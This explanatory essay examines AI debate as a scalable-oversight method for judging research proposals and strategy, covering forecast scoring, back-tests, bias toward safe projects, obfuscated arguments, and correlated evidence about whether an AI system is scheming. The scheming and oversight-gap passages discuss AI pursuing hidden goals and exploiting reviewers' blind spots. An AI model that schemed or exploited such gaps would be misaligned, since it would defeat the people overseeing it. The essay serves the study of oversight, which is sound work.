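If the judge funds the detector, nobody scores Bob's forecasts about his tests. Debaters who win by exaggerating still get penalized, but nobody checks whether the judge was right to reject the losing proposals. A judge who turned down every unusual project could have an excellent record, because the projects she funded would mostly work. The laboratory could fund the losing proposal in a randomly chosen one out of ten decisions and give those results ten times the weight. It would learn what the judge tends to miss, but it would go against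 her verdict 10% of the time.

### Slow results, hindsight and safe bets

Scoring by outcomes is slow. In the example, Alice is a better forecaster than Bob by 0.08 points on average, but her lead on a single forecast is either +0.48 or −0.32, so it takes about 100 forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A laboratory that funds 20 projects a year and gets one independent forecast from each would need five years, and by then it would have replaced both debaters with newer models. Delayed outcomes are therefore of little use for training debaters, but they are more useful for checking judges, because a laboratory can keep the same judges or judging rules for much longer.

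Debaters could instead forecast results that arrive within days, such as whether a first experiment will work. This would give plenty of feedback, but on short-term prediction rather than on choosing research directions. A physicist in 1880 might have predicted the next measurement of the speed of light very well and still have recommended a career studying the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

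A back-test avoids the delay by using past decisions with known outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have learned the results in training. The judge must not know them either. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more predictable than people who didn't know it did.

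Anthropic ran something close to a back-test on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Several models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this is not a fair comparison with people, because it picked moments when the researcher had room for improvement. The judge also couldn't see how the model's step would have turned out, as it could with the researcher's, because nobody had tried it. Judges in a back-tested debate would have the same problem whenever a debater defended an option that people had not chosen.

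Debate may also favour safe projects because they are easy to defend. Suppose Bob's project has a 90% chance of producing 10 units of benefit, and Alice's has a 10% chance of producing 200. Alice's is worth more on average, 20 units against 9. But Bob can truthfully tell the judge that Alice's project will probably fail, and a judge who sees such projects fail nine times out of ten will learn to prefer ones like Bob's.

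A whole programme carries less risk than a single project. If the laboratory funds 20 independent projects like Alice's, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Bowkis and colleagues treat steering a body of research as a separate hard task, since someone has to judge whether it is broad enough as well as whether each direction is worthwhile. A debate between two proposals doesn't address breadth. It would be better for Alice to propose the whole programme and for Bob to propose replacing one project with another, so that the judge has to consider how the swap affects the rest of the programme.

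The case for a research direction may also run to dozens of steps, which leaves room for an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Irving writes in a forum comment that most later experiments on debate and similar methods have been too small to detect this problem. Forecasts help a little, since a bad result can refute a conclusion even if nobody finds the faulty step. But by then the laboratory has spent the money, so the judge should insist on at least one forecast that would fail early if the argument were wrong.

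A conclusion can be overconfident even when no single step is at fault. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten would look reassuring even if the system were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 6.

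Bob could examine every paper and find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence like this. Bob should at least be able to challenge the combination by naming an assumption the papers share. The judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, and she could not learn that from any experiment in the ten papers.

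### Whether evaluating research is easier than doing it

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation. Reviewing a paper takes hours, while writing one takes months. If the same is true of research directions, people can supervise AI researchers more capable than themselves, and debate makes that supervision easier still.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagrees. He argues that a customer who doesn't understand a problem can't tell whether someone else has solved it. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm outside air into the room through every gap. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews.

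The example is a good argument against relying on customers' approval but a weaker one against debate. Bob could tell the buyer to hold a strip of paper by the gap under the door and watch which way it moves, even if she hadn't thought of that test herself. Debate helps much less when no such test exists.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that a lot of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, seems like normal science, which he thinks humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual research, such as arguments about how systems far more capable than today's would behave, which people cannot settle by experiment or proof. A commenter on the essay adds that research on making AI more capable eventually faces objective measures such as revenue, and that a company can recover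 from failures there and try again. Alignment research, the commenter argues, has to rely on fallible human judgment, and some failures may be permanent.

Bowkis, Irving and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave AI systems with the errors that reviewers don't notice. Some errors may also be unlike the ones humans make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the experimenters were looking for.

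An opponent trained on the same data might spot such a mistake sooner than a person would, or might have the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a judgment into parts still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this is true for alignment research. Irving writes that "people love to be optimistic" about whether new safety schemes might work, a bias that adding more judges would not average out.

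The NeurIPS results support both camps. Reviewers can reject bad work much faster than anyone could do good work, as Leike says. They are much worse at choosing among respectable papers, and research directors spend most of their time on choices of that kind. The case for debate is therefore strongest when it is used to filter out proposals with a demonstrable flaw. Its verdicts between sound proposals deserve much less trust until someone has compared many of them with how the research turned out.

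### Secrecy and rivals in strategy

A competitor or a hostile government may react to a strategy, whereas a research problem doesn't change when someone decides to study it. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a price cut if its rival kept its own price, and lose 5 if the rival matched the cut. The cut is worthwhile if the chance of a match is below two-thirds, so the debaters would argue about how likely a match is. If the rival can buy the same AI system and run the same debate, it can predict the verdict and prepare for it.

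The best strategy may then be unpredictable. Suppose a customs service can inspect one of two ports, and a smuggler would gain 6 by getting through the larger port and 4 by getting through the smaller. Alice argues for inspecting the larger port and wins the debate, since more is at stake there. The smuggler learns this and earns 4 every time at the smaller port. If the service instead inspects the larger port on a random 60% of days and the smaller port on the rest, the smuggler expects only 2.4 at either port. The debaters should therefore argue about how often to inspect each port, because the smuggler could exploit any answer that names a single port, even if the debaters were perfect.

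Secrecy removes several safeguards a developer could use elsewhere. A defence ministry can't show its evidence to a jury of citizens or publish a sample of its verdicts for outsiders to check. A debater might also appeal to intelligence the judge isn't allowed to see, so the rules should exclude any evidence she can't inspect, even if some of it is true and important. The transcript is also dangerous, because it contains the best objections a capable opposing debater could find to the plan the ministry adopted.

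Scoring forecasts is also harder. Suppose Bob says there is a 70% chance that a hostile state will blockade a port unless the government sends ships. The government sends them and no blockade follows. The ships may have deterred the other state, or it may never have planned a blockade. A laboratory could sometimes fund a losing proposal at random to see what it had missed, but no responsible government would leave a port undefended to test a forecast. It could randomize smaller decisions, such as which shipping companies receive a warning letter, and hope that debaters who forecast their effects well also forecast blockades well.
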